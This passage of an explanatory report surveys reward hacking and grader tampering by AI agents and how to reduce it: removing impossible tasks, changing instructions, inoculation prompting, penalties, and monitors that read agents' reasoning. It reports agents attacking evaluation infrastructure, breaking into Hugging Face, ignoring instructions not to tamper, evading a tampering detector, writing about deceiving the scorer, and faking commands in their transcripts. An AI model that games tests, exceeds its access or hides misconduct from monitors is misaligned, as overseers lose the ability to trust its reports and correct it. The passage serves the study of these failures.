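Removing impossible tasks could also help, because an agent with an honest way to succeed has less to gain from attacking the grader. Based on OpenAI's figures, an unsolved ExploitGym task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up on the agents' message board. But impossible tasks are hard to identify, since some of the 198 may just be very hard, and it is difficult to establish that nobody can exploit a weakness.

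### Changing the instructions

The largest effect in any of these reports came from changing both the agents' instructions and the software around them. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the agents had the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's public products. The comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed, and it counted attacks on infrastructure, not altered tests or logs.

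Other agents tampered despite their instructions. The Darwin Gödel Machine was told to leave the markers alone, and Golechha and colleagues asked their models not to use the loopholes, but training rewarded those models every time they ignored the request and passed. Instructions may restrain a finished model, but they are a weak defence during training that rewards breaking them.

Inoculation prompting is meant to limit the side effects of hacking rather than the hacking itself. The trainer tells the model that hacking is acceptable in this setting, in the hope that the model won't come to see itself as a rule-breaker and behave badly elsewhere.

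Golechha and colleagues compared six prompts on the smaller Olmo model, ranging from a request to hack to a ban on it. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when asked to and latest when forbidden. On two of the tests, the highest misalignment came from models trained with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. But each prompt had only one training run, and a setting used in these runs may have kept misalignment low throughout. MacDiarmid and colleagues had obtained clearer results, so this finding justifies repeating the experiment but not yet rejecting the method.

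### Penalties and monitors

Penalties have reduced tampering in language models without eliminating it. In Denison and colleagues' experiment, reward tampering developed from flattery, and some remained after training against flattery. OpenAI plans to add training signals that discourage misaligned behaviour, including the exploitation of graders, but these can only discourage behaviour that they detect. In REALab, an agent trained against a tampering detector found a way of moving the blocks that the detector missed. MONA's one-step training would not necessarily help either, because an agent can change a grader in a single step.

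Trainers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point, which helps to keep training stable. In two comparisons by Golechha and colleagues, models with the higher penalty still learned to hack, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Two comparisons can't establish that the penalty caused this. If it did, a routine training setting can make hacking harder to spot in a model's reasoning.

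OpenAI now relies partly on monitors that read agents' written reasoning. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because these agents wrote quite openly about deceiving the scorer, but no agent had been trained against the monitor.

On its MALT dataset, METR found that monitors caught reward hacking about as well without the agent's reasoning as with it, because the cheating was usually visible in the agent's code and other output. The faked commands of July 2026 make that output less reliable as evidence. When an agent can make its transcript show a command it never ran, a monitor has to rely more on the agent's written reasoning.
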